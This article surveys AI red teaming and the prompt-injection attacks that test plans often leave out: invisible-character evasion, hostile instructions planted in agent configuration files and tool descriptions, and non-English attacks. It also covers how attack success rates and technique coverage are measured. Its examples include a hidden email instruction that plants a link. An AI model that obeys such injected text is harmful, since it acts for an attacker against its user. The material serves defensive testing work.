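# What AI red teaming leaves untested: evasion techniques, configuration injection and non-English languages

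## What a red-team test plan contains

AI red teaming is the practice of deliberately attacking an AI system to find harmful or insecure behaviour before other people do. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", often in collaboration with the developers. Most systems tested today run on a large language model, a program that has learned from a huge body of text to continue or answer the text it receives. Some of these systems are chatbots, and others are AI agents, which can also take actions such as running commands, editing files or sending email.

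A red-team test plan specifies what the team attacks, which attacks and languages it uses, how often it runs them, and how it grades the results. In *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) describe the main aim of red teaming as coverage, a complete view of the ways a system can do harm. No plan achieves that, and results hold only for what the plan included, so a team that reports no successful attacks has learned very little about the attacks it didn't try.

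### Origins

The term "red team" comes from military exercises. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812. Blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government with the Soviet Union as the red side. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) dates the US military's formal use of the term to the 1960s. According to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024), members of a military force played the enemy and probed their own side's defences.

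Computer security adopted red teaming in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency began sending independent teams against classified systems. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) suggested red teaming for AI, and Microsoft founded its AI red team that year. According to Majumdar and colleagues, few people in AI outside military and security circles knew the term when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Within a year, the hacker conference DEF CON had hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise yet.

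*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI red teaming should count as a specialised branch of security red teaming. It draws on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about security red teams. None of the security papers described a team exploiting an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported a pre-engagement stage. In that stage, a security team agrees its scope and rules with the organisation it will attack, and produces the test plan.

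### How red teaming differs from a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a fixed scoring method, so anyone can use it to compare models. Red teaming takes much more human effort but can find kinds of harm that no existing dataset covers, as Microsoft's red team explains in Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. A red team can also act as an adaptive attacker, changing its attack after seeing how the target responds.

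Attacks developed for a particular model can succeed far more often than known ones. In the experiments described in NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time against an agent running on a Claude 3.5 Sonnet model from October 2024. Red teamers then developed new attacks for that model, and the best of them succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had not used during development. The model is now two years old and these rates are out of date, but a team that had run only the known attacks would have reported 11% in good faith. Newer models have also failed against human attackers. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes more than 400 participants making over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models, with at least one success against every model.

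*What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, treats red teaming as one phase of a broader testing process and warns against using the term for the whole process.

### The target

Red-team test plans have no settled format. The standards bodies ISO and IEC registered a project for guidance on AI red teaming in April 2025. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* proposes that planners at least write down what they are testing, which attacker they have in mind, which weakness they are looking for and what counts as success.

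A red team can test a bare model, which it reaches directly through a programming interface, or the whole system that people use. The whole system includes a good deal of ordinary software and often a guardrail, which is a filter or classifier around the model that blocks unwanted inputs or outputs. For example, a bank might put a small program in front of its chatbot to stop any message that contains a full card number before it reaches the model.

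Testing the bare model leaves out the software around it. Such a test can turn up failures that a guardrail would stop before they reached a user, and it misses failures that exist only in the surrounding software. Bullwinkel and colleagues found one such flaw in an AI video-processing service, where an outdated media component let an attacker reach internal resources without affecting the model's behaviour. The OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, a public guide for security testers, therefore recommends sending attacks through the same interface and filters that the product uses. A bare model also loads no project files and connects to no outside tools, so a plan that tests only the bare model excludes every attack that arrives through them.

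### The entry points

An entry point is any place where text or settings can reach the system. A simple chatbot has one, the chat box, but an agent has many more because the user's message is only a small part of what its model receives.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a user's request. Codex builds a list of items and gives each a role that indicates how much weight its content should carry: system first, then developer, user and assistant. Outside tools join the list through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to agents. The software news site InfoQ (2026) includes AGENTS.md, a file of instructions for coding agents, among the inputs.

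| Order | Part of the input | What it holds | Who can write it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | System message | The provider's general rules | The model's provider |
| 2 | Tool definitions | Name, description and parameters of each tool | The agent's maker, the provider, and the authors of any MCP server the user connects |
| 3 | Instructions | Rules specific to the model | The agent's maker, or the user through a settings file |
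| 4 | Developer messages | Permissions, and optional text from the user's settings | The agent's maker and the user |
| 5 | User instructions | Guidance from files such as AGENTS.md | Anyone who can edit those files |
| 6 | Environment | Current folder and command shell | The agent's software |
| 7 | User's message | The request itself | The user |
| 8 | Tool output | Results of commands, contents of files and other material the agent fetches | Whoever wrote that material |

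The last row repeats until the model produces a final answer. Each time the model asks for a tool, the software runs it, appends the output to the list and sends everything back to the model. An MCP server can change its list of tools during a conversation. The sandbox that Bolin describes restricts the agent's own command shell but does not cover MCP tools, which have to enforce their own limits.

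Other agents follow a similar pattern. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* describes what its coding agent, Claude Code, loads before the user types anything. The system prompt loads first, and the user never sees it. The agent also loads an instruction file (CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md), its saved memory, the names of MCP tools and short descriptions of its skills. Many assistants then search a collection of documents, such as a company's internal wiki, and copy the most relevant passages into the input.

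The model receives all of this as one body of text. The roles rank the parts, but current designs don't clearly separate trusted instructions from outside data, and NIST identifies this as the flaw that attackers exploit.

So a plan that tests only the chat box covers only row 7. OWASP AI Exchange tells testers to list every surface through which outside input arrives, and gives four examples: user input, retrieved documents, tool outputs and messages between agents. A team that used these examples as a checklist would miss the files that an agent loads at start-up.

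### The attacks

Almost every plan includes two families of attack. One is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to produce what its safety training taught it to refuse. For example, a model that has learned to refuse requests for insults might write them as dialogue when a user asks for a scene in a play where a rude innkeeper greets a guest.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of the application or the user. In direct injection, the attacker types the text. For example, a furniture shop sets up an assistant to discuss only furniture, but a visitor tells it to ignore that restriction and write a limerick, and it does. In indirect injection, the text is inside content that the model reads while doing another task. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of an assistant that summarises email. A scammer sends a message with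 a hidden instruction to include a certain link, and the assistant puts the link in its summary. The user is the victim and may never see the instruction.

A test plan needs a list of attacks and a decision about how far to vary them. OWASP AI Exchange starts from a base set, tailors it to the product and then adds a variation step, in which testers swap words for synonyms, apply encodings or change the formatting. This step is needed because a model or guardrail may recognise an attack in its usual wording but miss the same request in another form. If the team skips it, the results cover only the usual wording.

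Some exclusions are sensible. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a small model may not understand an encoded instruction at all, so testing it with advanced encodings probably wastes money. That reasoning depends on the model, so a plan reused unchanged for a more capable successor will wrongly exclude those tests.

### The languages

A test plan that does not mention language usually covers only English. Majumdar and colleagues report that most testing processes are still limited to English. Singapore's AI safety challenge of late 2024 was an exception, covering nine countries and languages, according to Kennedy and colleagues. Microsoft's red team also tested its Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. It found that refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over surprisingly well, even though the later stage of training had used only English. All four languages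 have plenty of written text, and Bullwinkel and colleagues leave open how far the finding extends to languages with less.

### The number of attempts

Language models are probabilistic, so a model can refuse an input on one attempt and comply with it on the next. If an attack works once in a hundred tries, a single attempt has a 1% chance of exposing it, 25 attempts have a 22% chance and 392 attempts have a 98% chance. (For a success probability *p* and *K* independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.) A plan that allows one attempt per attack will miss most rare failures.

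Testers usually summarize the results as an attack success rate, a term with more than one meaning. For example, they might try to get a recipe assistant to do five things outside its job, such as writing a limerick, with ten attempts at each. If six of the 50 attempts work, and four of the five goals are achieved at least once, the success rate is 12% when counted by attempt and 80% when counted by goal.

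Published comparisons have mixed up single-attempt and multiple-attempt success rates. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a study that reported a success rate of 89% for one jailbreak method and 31% for its rival. The 89% came from the most successful of 392 responses to each request, while the 31% came from a single response. In NIST's hijacking tests, making 25 attempts instead of one raised the average success rate over five tasks from 57% to 80% [with no change to the attacks](#).

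### The grader

A person, a simple keyword-matching program or another model has to decide whether each attack succeeded. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, model graders do well at simple tasks such as spotting hate speech but are less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine, where the team had to bring in experts. Agents are harder to grade because the harm may lie in an action. A grader that reads only the final answer will miss an email the agent sent along the way, and OWASP AI Exchange advises checking for such effects where they occur.

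Grading errors also distort the measured success rate, and the grader's overall accuracy does not show how. If *a* is the true success rate, *t* the share of real successes that the grader recognises and *f* the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes, the measured rate will on average be *ta* + *f*(1 − *a*). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true rate of 50%, with a grader that is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are 60% and 46%, so the second system looks safer, but only because the grader raises more false alarms on the first and misses more successes on the second.

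### The rules of engagement

Finally, the red team and the organisation agree on rules for what the team may do. Sinha and colleagues explain that in security work these rules set the scope, the type of attacker, the legal protections for testers, the deadlines for disclosing flaws and the actions that are forbidden. The rules prevent real damage, but they also rule out some tests. For example, if the shared code repository and the servers of outside tool suppliers are off limits, the team can plant test instructions only in copies that the organisation builds for the purpose.

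This kind of exclusion does little harm when readers of the results know about it. OWASP AI Exchange asks teams to report the categories they did not test, on the principle that "coverage gaps are findings".

### Three common omissions

Many plans use attacks in their ordinary wording and omit evasion techniques, which change an attack's form but keep its request, for example by adding characters that are invisible on screen but still reach the model. Many cover the chat box but omit configuration injection, in which an attacker plants hostile instructions or settings in the files or tool descriptions that an agent loads during set-up. Many also test in English but omit attacks in the other languages the system understands. These gaps concern an attack's form, its entry point and its language, so fixing one leaves the other two open, and an attacker can combine all three.

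## How coverage is measured, and what the measurements show

An attack success rate is an average over the attacks a team ran, so attacks the team didn't run don't affect it. A system with a serious untested weakness can therefore get the same score as a system without that weakness. To find out what a test missed, a team has to compare the attacks it ran with a list of attacks it could have run.

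### Why a partial test looks too good

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, state the problem as an inequality. They divide prompt injections into classes according to how the attacker builds the text. For each class *c*, *R*(*c*) is the survival rate: the share of scenarios in which the system holds out against an attacker who tries as hard as possible but uses only that class. One class that works is enough for an attacker, so the lowest of these rates is the one that matters. If *C* contains all the classes and *S* contains only those the team tested, then

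min *R*(*c*) over *S* ≥ min *R*(*c*) over *C*

Every class in *S* is also in *C*, so the lowest rate in *C* can't be higher than the lowest rate in *S*. The two are equal if the team happened to test the weakest class. Otherwise, the system looks more robust than it is. Leaving out classes can never make it look less robust.

For example, suppose a travel assistant resists plain commands in 95% of scenarios, false claims of authority in 90% and encoded text in 40%. A team that leaves out encoded text will report a worst case of 90%. Even the lowest rate is optimistic, because a real attacker can switch between classes of attack. If plain commands defeat a system in 10% of scenarios and false claims of authority defeat it in a different 10%, the system resists either class alone in 90% of scenarios, but resists an attacker who tries both in only 80%.

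A team can also permit a technique without testing it properly. Damianakis and Psounis cite Google DeepMind's results for its Gemini 3.8 Flash model, which withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios at 150 attempts each. When the testers restricted the attacker to turn injection, which imitates a new turn in the conversation, the model withstood it in only 36%. The general attacker apparently had not used turn injection as effectively as it could have.

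### The PIAtlas classes

The inequality is of practical use only with a list of classes. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) provide one, called PIAtlas, in *SoK*. They held the attacker's request fixed and asked what else in the text an attacker could change. For example, an attacker who wants an email assistant to send meeting notes to an outside address can give a bare order, make it look like a system notice, write it in code, add a reason to obey it, set it inside a game, or dictate the form of the reply. These six options correspond to the six classes, which divide into 34 techniques and 131 more specific sub-techniques.

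Damianakis and Psounis call their choice of six classes a heuristic and set conditions for adding or merging classes. To check it, they reviewed 1,488 categories from 44 earlier classifications and matched 779 to at least one of the six classes. The other 709 described something else, such as the attacker's goal or how the text arrived, and none required a seventh class.

### What existing attack sets contain

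The same paper applies the classes to 8,663 attack templates. A template is the reusable part of an attack, without the specific request. The curated set consists of 4,663 templates from thirteen published benchmarks. The other 4,000 are a random sample from LLMail-Inject, a public competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant with working defences and could revise failed attacks.

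| Class | What the attacker changes | Example | Share of curated templates | Share of competition templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | An order to drop earlier instructions | 99% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source | Text laid out like a system notice | 35% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | How easily a person or filter can read the text | Encoded text, another language or invisible characters | 5% | 69% |
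| Social engineering | The reason to comply | A claim to be the user's boss | 29% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | The situation | A game or fictional world | 14% | 4% |
| Output coercion | The form of the reply | A ban on refusing | 8% | 12% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because one attack can belong to several classes. The median curated template combines two classes and three techniques.

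Claude Opus 5.5 labelled each template by listing every technique it found and quoting the words that showed it. The paper's first author then labelled 300 templates without seeing the model's labels or knowing where the templates came from. The two sets of labels matched closely, with an F1 score of 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques. (An F1 score takes account of both missed and false labels, and 1 is a perfect match.) However, the first author was the only checker and had helped devise the classes, so the check can't show whether outsiders would apply them the same way.

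The gap is widest for obfuscation, which includes most evasion techniques. People who faced working defences disguised their text far more often than benchmark authors did, so a team that takes its attacks from these benchmarks will hardly test disguised text.

Some individual benchmarks are narrower still. Damianakis and Psounis count a class as present when at least 5% of a benchmark's templates use it. By that measure, InjecAgent and ASB cover two classes each, and AgentDojo and AgentDyn cover four each. Researchers commonly use these four benchmarks to evaluate defences for agents, and none of them has a template with scenario framing. Even these counts overstate coverage, because all the obfuscation in AgentDojo and AgentDyn comes from four templates that write part of the instruction as data. A defence can therefore get credit for the whole obfuscation class without being tested on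 invisible characters.

The 69% figure comes from one competition against one kind of assistant, and English is overrepresented in the wider collection of attacks. It also counts attempts whether or not they worked, and only about 1.4% of the competition's distinct entries reached their goal. The 5% figure depends heavily on ASB, which supplies 2,000 of the curated templates and has almost no obfuscation. Without ASB the share would be about 9%, still far below 69%.

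Damianakis and Psounis also classified thirteen real attacks that became public between 2024 and 2026, but found obfuscation in only one, or two if documented variants count. In an attack on the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, for example, the instruction was plain text in a source-code comment, and only a variant added invisible characters. Many of the attacks relied mainly on how the text reached the model. Thirteen cases, most involving systems connected to tools, are too few to justify dropping obfuscation from a test plan. The attackers may also have skipped obfuscation because plain text still worked against these systems.

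### How the mix of attacks changes a score

An example with invented numbers shows how much the mix of attacks matters. Suppose plain attacks on a system succeed 5% of the time and obfuscated attacks 60%. If obfuscated attacks make up a share *m* of the test, the overall success rate is 0.05(1 − *m*) + 0.60*m*. The rate is 7.75% when 5% of the attacks are obfuscated, as in the curated set, and 42.95% when 69% are, as in the competition.

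The developers now consider two fixes. One cuts the success rate of obfuscated attacks from 60% to 10%, and the other cuts the success rate of plain attacks from 5% to 1%.

| Version of the system | Score with 5% obfuscation | Score with 69% obfuscation |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 7.75% | 42.95% |
| Obfuscated attacks repaired | 5.25% | 8.45% |
| Plain attacks repaired | 3.95% | 41.71% |

On the mix that resembles the benchmarks, the repair for plain attacks looks better, although it leaves a class of attack that works 60% of the time. Developers who relied on that score would pick the wrong repair if their attackers behaved like the people in the competition. Reporting a separate success rate for each class avoids this problem, because the 5% and 60% rates don't depend on the mix.

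### Technique coverage

In *AUTOPI*, Damianakis and Psounis also propose reporting technique coverage alongside the success rate. Technique coverage is the share of listed techniques with which an attacker succeeded at least once against a given target, across a whole benchmark. They calculate the same share for classes and sub-techniques. This is narrower than the usual meaning of coverage because techniques that the attacker tried without success don't count. A low figure can mean that the attacker tried few techniques or that the target was robust. A team that wants to know what it tested must also record which techniques it tried.

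Their tool, AutoPI, is designed for high technique coverage. The full version first tries the benchmark's own fixed attack. If that fails, a language model writes a new injection for each of the 132 sub-techniques on the tool's list, which has one more than the published version. A judge model then diagnoses the failures, and the first model writes up to three variants of each failed injection. The tool stops at the first success or after 529 attempts. Damianakis and Psounis had Claude Opus 5.5 label the techniques in each successful text three times, without telling it which tool had produced the text. They counted a technique if at least two of the three labels agreed.

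AutoPI was tested against the open model Qwen3.6-35B on AgentDojo, where each scenario pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. It was compared with three other attackers. CtH is a model trained with reinforcement learning to attack, PIMiner builds a library of strategies in advance, and AutoDojo has a model rewrite injections without advance training.

| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Techniques that succeeded (of 34) |
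|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo's fixed attack | 10.4% | 5 |
| AutoPI, full sweep of the list | 42.9% | 31 |
| AutoPI, rewriting the fixed attack | 68.2% | 20 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 |
| CtH | 84.1% | 21 |
| AutoDojo | 62.2% (without the hardest of the four task groups) | 21 |

CtH broke about twice as many scenarios as the full sweep, but with ten fewer techniques. The table's comparison isn't perfectly even, because AutoPI, PIMiner and CtH were each limited to at most the computing power of the full sweep for the scenario figures, while the rival tools' technique counts come from longer runs. The two versions of AutoPI offer a cleaner comparison. With 529 attempts per scenario, rewriting the fixed attack broke 67.0% of scenarios with 20 techniques, while the full sweep broke 42.9% with 31. A team that looked only at success rate would choose the version that found fewer kinds of weakness. AutoPI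 also succeeded with encoded text and by switching languages, which none of the rival tools did.

AutoPI writes its attacks from the same list that the researchers use to score it, so the comparison is partly circular. When Damianakis and Psounis compared 98 successes from each attacker, AutoPI averaged 22.9 techniques and PIMiner 20.4, a much smaller lead than the headline 31 to 22. They also used a measure of how much the texts differed that didn't rely on the list. PIMiner matched AutoPI on one version of this measure and beat it on another, but AutoPI led on both once they removed the scenarios that the fixed attack could already break. On a second benchmark, with only eight successes from each attacker, PIMiner led by 16.9 techniques to 8.8, partly because it combines more techniques in each text. AutoPI therefore does have an advantage on AgentDojo, but a smaller one than in the headline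 figures.

The evidence from a stronger target, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, is thin. AutoPI broke 6 of 97 scenarios, CtH and PIMiner broke 5 each, and the fixed attack broke 4. The paper's claim of up to 400% higher class coverage on this model comes from comparing five classes for AutoPI with one for AutoDojo. AutoPI's technique coverage was only 9 of 34, but it tried the whole list on every scenario it failed to break, so the low figure mostly reflects the model's resistance.

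A technique that never succeeds in a test may still work against the model. Against Qwen, 54 sub-techniques appear in none of the full sweep's successes. Some may have come too late in the order, because the tool stops once it has broken a scenario and leaves most obfuscation until near the end. Three techniques failed throughout the sweep but worked for another tool.

### Counting distinct vulnerabilities

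*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) uses a different unit, the vulnerability, defined as a combination of a consequence, a method and a place where the attacker puts the text. For example, an assistant might send an unauthorised email because of a false action item in a calendar entry. If the same item makes the assistant delete a file, that is a second vulnerability.

Their tool has an Explore part, which looks for new attacks, and an Exploit part, which works on promising ones to test how far they extend. When each part ran alone, Exploit succeeded more often than Explore (45.5% of tests versus 40.0%) but found fewer than a third as many distinct vulnerabilities (24 versus 81). Together they succeeded in 52.4% of tests and found 96 vulnerabilities.

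These success rates measure the share of individual tests that succeeded, while AutoPI's rates measure the share of scenarios that it broke at least once, so readers can't compare the 45.5% with AutoPI's 42.9%.

The two measures can also rank defences differently. Of the three defences that He and colleagues tested, PI-Guard reduced the attack success rate most, but MELON reduced the number of distinct vulnerabilities most, from 96 to 78. A developer choosing between them would have to decide which reduction matters more.

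A coverage figure also depends on what is counted. He et al. report that their tool exploited all 27 places where the benchmarks let an attacker put text. It also exploited 60 of the 61 tools that read data, but only 52 of the 90 that carry out actions, such as sending a payment. An accurate summary could therefore give coverage as 100%, 98% or 58%. The 27 places all come from the benchmarks, so the 100% figure doesn't cover entry points that the benchmarks lack.

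### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison of success rates. One is conceptual coherence, which requires both rates to estimate quantities that make sense to compare. Their analogy is a medical study that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another, which couldn't show which treatment was better even with perfect data. Comparing 392 responses with a single response fails in the same way.

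The other condition is measurement validity, which means that the test must accurately measure what it claims to measure. An uneven grader or badly chosen requests can break this condition. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 requests that another study had presented as harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests about political activities, they judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A model that answers such requests gets a high attack success rate without doing anything wrong.

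Chouldechova and colleagues ask testers to define what a success rate estimates by specifying the attacker's goals, the conditions of the attack and what counts as success. The mix of techniques is one of those conditions. In the invented example, 7.75% and 42.95% are both correct, but they are success rates for different attackers, so a developer can't use them to show that one system is safer than another.

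The same reasoning applies to ASPIRE. He and colleagues report that it had a success rate of 52.4% on AgentDojo against a Gemini 3.7 Flash agent, while two published rival tools reached at most 0.7%. But ASPIRE chose which consequences to aim for and wrote the harmless user request that triggered each attack, whereas the rivals had to use the benchmark's fixed user tasks. Some of the gap may therefore come from ASPIRE having an easier assignment, and the results don't show how much.

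When Damianakis and Psounis gave each attacker the same computing power, CtH had 41 attempts per scenario and AutoPI's full sweep had 529. This is a fair way to compare what attackers can achieve with a given amount of computing power, but a company that blocks attackers after one failed attempt needs the success rate for the first attempt, which was 42.6% for CtH, 31.9% for PIMiner and 10.4% for AutoPI.

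None of this matters if a red team only wants to show that a failure can happen. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt that kind of work from their argument, since one real example is enough.

### What a full PIAtlas score can leave out

PIAtlas deliberately leaves out how the text reaches the model. Damianakis and Psounis treat a hostile tool description as a new channel for a familiar kind of attack, so it adds no new technique to the list. AutoPI puts its text only where the benchmark allows. A team could therefore succeed with all 34 techniques by email without ever testing a configuration file.

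PIAtlas also gives little weight to language, counting language switching as one technique within obfuscation. AutoPI broke a travel scenario with an instruction written entirely in French, and one such success is enough for full credit. Successes in twenty more languages would not raise the score, and a team that tested only in English could still cover 33 of the 34 techniques, or 97%.

For these reasons, a test plan needs separate coverage figures for techniques, entry points and languages. Suppose an agent has eight entry points and serves users in 20 languages. A team that tries the 33 other techniques through one entry point in one language has tested 33 of 5,280 combinations, or one in 160.

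## Why test plans leave these attacks out

Most organisations keep their test plans private. The largest AI developers disclose part of theirs in system cards, which they publish with new models to describe the tests and results, but they rarely explain why they left some attacks out. Evidence about the reasons comes mainly from the design of automated attackers, the instructions for testing tools and the rules researchers set for their own experiments.

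### What developers report testing

According to Damianakis and Psounis, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all report results on IPI Arena, a benchmark that tests agents with indirect prompt injections. Its open release has 41 scenarios. The agent uses tools in 18 of them, writes code in 15 and operates a computer in eight. Anthropic and Google replay a fixed set of attacks from the benchmark's public competition.

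The companies also run their own tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers direct and indirect injection, and its internal tests use GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to attack other models. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) explains how that attacker works and what it may change. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser-agent scenarios. Another Anthropic system card lists injection tests for tool use, coding and computer use.

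In the table below, "not stated" means only that the account gives no information. The developer may have run the test and described it elsewhere, or not at all.

| Account | Entry points | Disguised text | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra (robustness section) | User's messages; outside content in coding, tool use and computer use | Not stated | Not stated |
| Wallace and colleagues on GPT-Red | One message, one tool response or a few ordinary files; images. Privileged files such as AGENTS.md excluded | Character codes, in one published example | Several for direct injection, but not named |
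| The Decoder on Claude Opus 5 | Content that a browser agent reads | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic, headings of another card | Tool use, coding and computer use | Not stated | A multilingual test of factual honesty; not stated for injection |
| Damianakis and Psounis on Google's Gemini models | Tool use | Not stated | Not stated |

The table has only one explicit exclusion, the AGENTS.md file, and it applies to GPT-Red, not necessarily to every test at OpenAI. The public record therefore doesn't show whether these companies test invisible characters or injections in languages such as Thai.

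An average success rate can also hide a weakness to attacks that arrive by one route. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives an average success rate of 3.77% for indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol. It lists emails, webpages, uploaded files, code repositories and tool responses as possible routes for such attacks. If these five routes had equal weight, the same average could come from a model that fails equally often through each of them, or from one that fails about 19% of the time through code repositories and never through the other four.

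OpenAI dropped two older injection tests, "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling", saying that recent models' scores were too close to perfect to tell the models apart. Connectors link an agent to services such as Gmail and Google Calendar. OpenAI hasn't abandoned attacks through connectors, since GPT-Red also trained on them, but it no longer reports a separate score for them.

A nearly perfect score on one set of attacks may not carry over to another. Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts in OpenAI's internal test of indirect injection. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have at most about a 3% chance of succeeding in 15 attempts. On 1,810 curated attacks from IPI Arena, with safeguards enabled, attackers' estimated success rate against Astra over 15 attempts was 8.5%. That is much lower than the 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but well above 3%.

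According to Damianakis and Psounis, Anthropic trained a model to recognise injections in tool results, then found that early versions had become more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pastes, such as a stranger's email they want summarised. Tests that covered only tool results would have shown an improvement.

### Tools that leave the choice to the tester

Many teams use software that generates attacks and checks the answers. One such tool, Promptfoo, has a plugin for testing invisible characters. According to Promptfoo's *ASCII Smuggling for LLMs*, the plugin combines innocent visible text with a hidden instruction and checks whether the output follows the instruction. Testers include the plugin by adding its name to a settings file. It is unclear from the instructions whether any ready-made set of tests already contains it.

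A tester who has never heard of invisible characters has little reason to look for the plugin that tests for them. Having to select tests by name is therefore a plausible reason teams leave this one out, but we can't tell from one tool's instructions how often that happens.

Adding the plugin may not be enough either. According to Promptfoo, attackers usually combine invisible characters with other techniques, such as indirect prompt injection, and can hide them in images, PDFs and databases. A team that runs the plugin only through the chat box could mark invisible characters as tested without trying any of those routes.

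### Automated attackers that repeat what works

The evidence is better for a cause within automated red teaming. Many of these tools learn from successful attacks, so they repeat what has already worked. Suppose one technique works 30% of the time and another works 10% of the time. An attacker with 100 attempts can expect 30 successes if it uses only the first technique, but 20 if it splits its attempts equally between the two. If the reward depends only on the number of successes, it discourages the attacker from testing the second technique.

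PIMiner, from *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026), is one example of how this happens. It builds a library of attack strategies from experience. For each scenario, one model chooses up to three strategies from the library, with instructions to start from scratch only if none plausibly fits. A second model writes the attack, using notes on what worked in earlier scenarios. After the run, a third model adds each success to the library as an example, and creates a new strategy only if no existing one explains how the attack worked.

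The library started empty and grew to seven strategies during training on two benchmarks and four target models. Two strategies account for about 80% of the examples. One presents the malicious action as a required step in an official procedure (50 examples), and the other imitates a new message from the user (29). The remaining five have one to eight examples each. As Wang and colleagues describe them, none of the seven depends on invisible characters or a change of language.

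These counts cover only successes, so they don't show what PIMiner tried that failed. The two leading strategies may be the best ones against those models. But the mix of strategies also depended on the target model. All eight examples of one strategy came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a team that had trained PIMiner only on the other three models might never have found it.

OpenAI had the same problem with GPT-Red. In early experiments, the attacker trained against a single defender and often ended up with a narrow class of strategies. Wallace and colleagues then trained it against many defenders with different strengths, so that no single strategy would work against all of them. In one run with nine defenders, they tried the attacks that had succeeded against each model on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for weaknesses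 specific to each model. Damianakis and Psounis report that RL-Hammer, another attacker trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), also tends to settle on one pattern.

Developers have known about this since at least 2024, when OpenAI wrote that earlier automated attackers "often repeat known attack strategies" or produce new attacks that don't work. Its researchers tried adding a reward for variety to the usual reward for success. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the trained attacker produced more varied attacks over successive steps. Models without that training didn't benefit from extra steps, even when the prompt asked for variety.

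Repetition can also affect the defences that developers build from the results. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares red-team runs with and without a reward for variety. The researchers measured how well a fixed set of attack patterns accounted for the new attacks, so a rising score suggests repetition. They also tested the defending model on a family of attacks held out from training.

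| Run | Repetition score, start to end | Success rate of the unfamiliar attacks, start to end |
|---|---|---|
| Without the reward for variety | 0.797 to 0.860 | 20% to 25% |
| With the reward for variety | 0.777 to 0.659 | 50% to 20% |

The repetition scores moved in opposite directions, as the researchers had hoped. The evidence of better defence is weaker because the second run began with a more vulnerable model and so had more room to improve. The final success rates differ by only five percentage points, and the experiment used one small model.

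How a developer defines variety also matters. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Google rewards its automated attacker for fundamentally different techniques, not for rewordings of old ones. Without that distinction, an attacker could collect the reward by repeatedly rephrasing the same fake system notice.

Even with a well-designed reward, an attacker is limited to the attacks its experiment allows. When OpenAI trained GPT-Red to write jailbreaks, OpenAI rejected attacks that didn't look like plausible user conversations. This kept the training realistic, but it may also have discouraged encoded or visibly odd text. Wallace and colleagues don't report whether it did.

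### Plans that cover only the model

Some researchers leave out the surrounding system on purpose. Wang and colleagues tested models without external defences, such as filters that detect injections or remove them from the input. They argue that attackers can adapt to these filters, and that the filters use more computing power and can make agents less useful. Other defences restrict an agent's actions with written policies, which are hard to apply to open-ended work such as summarising documents. Wang and colleagues also say that recent benchmarks, competitions and developers' own evaluations increasingly measure how well the model itself resists attacks.

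OpenAI did the same in Astra's jailbreak tests, which ran without the classifiers and other safeguards that protect the product. The card acknowledges that the results measure only one layer of protection. Testing without the safeguards is a sensible way to compare a new model with the last one, because changes in the filters can't affect the result. But it becomes a problem when a company that builds a product on the model treats the published score as a test of its own product.

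Majumdar and colleagues argue that this focus on the model is common and that red teams should examine the whole life of a system, starting before anyone builds it. SAIL, a catalogue of AI risks from the security vendor Pillar Security, lists the same risk as *Incomplete Red-Team Coverage*. In its example, an attacker takes over an assistant through a flawed plugin or a poisoned tool description after the red team has tested only the underlying model. The catalogue is a useful checklist, but it has no data on how often this happens.

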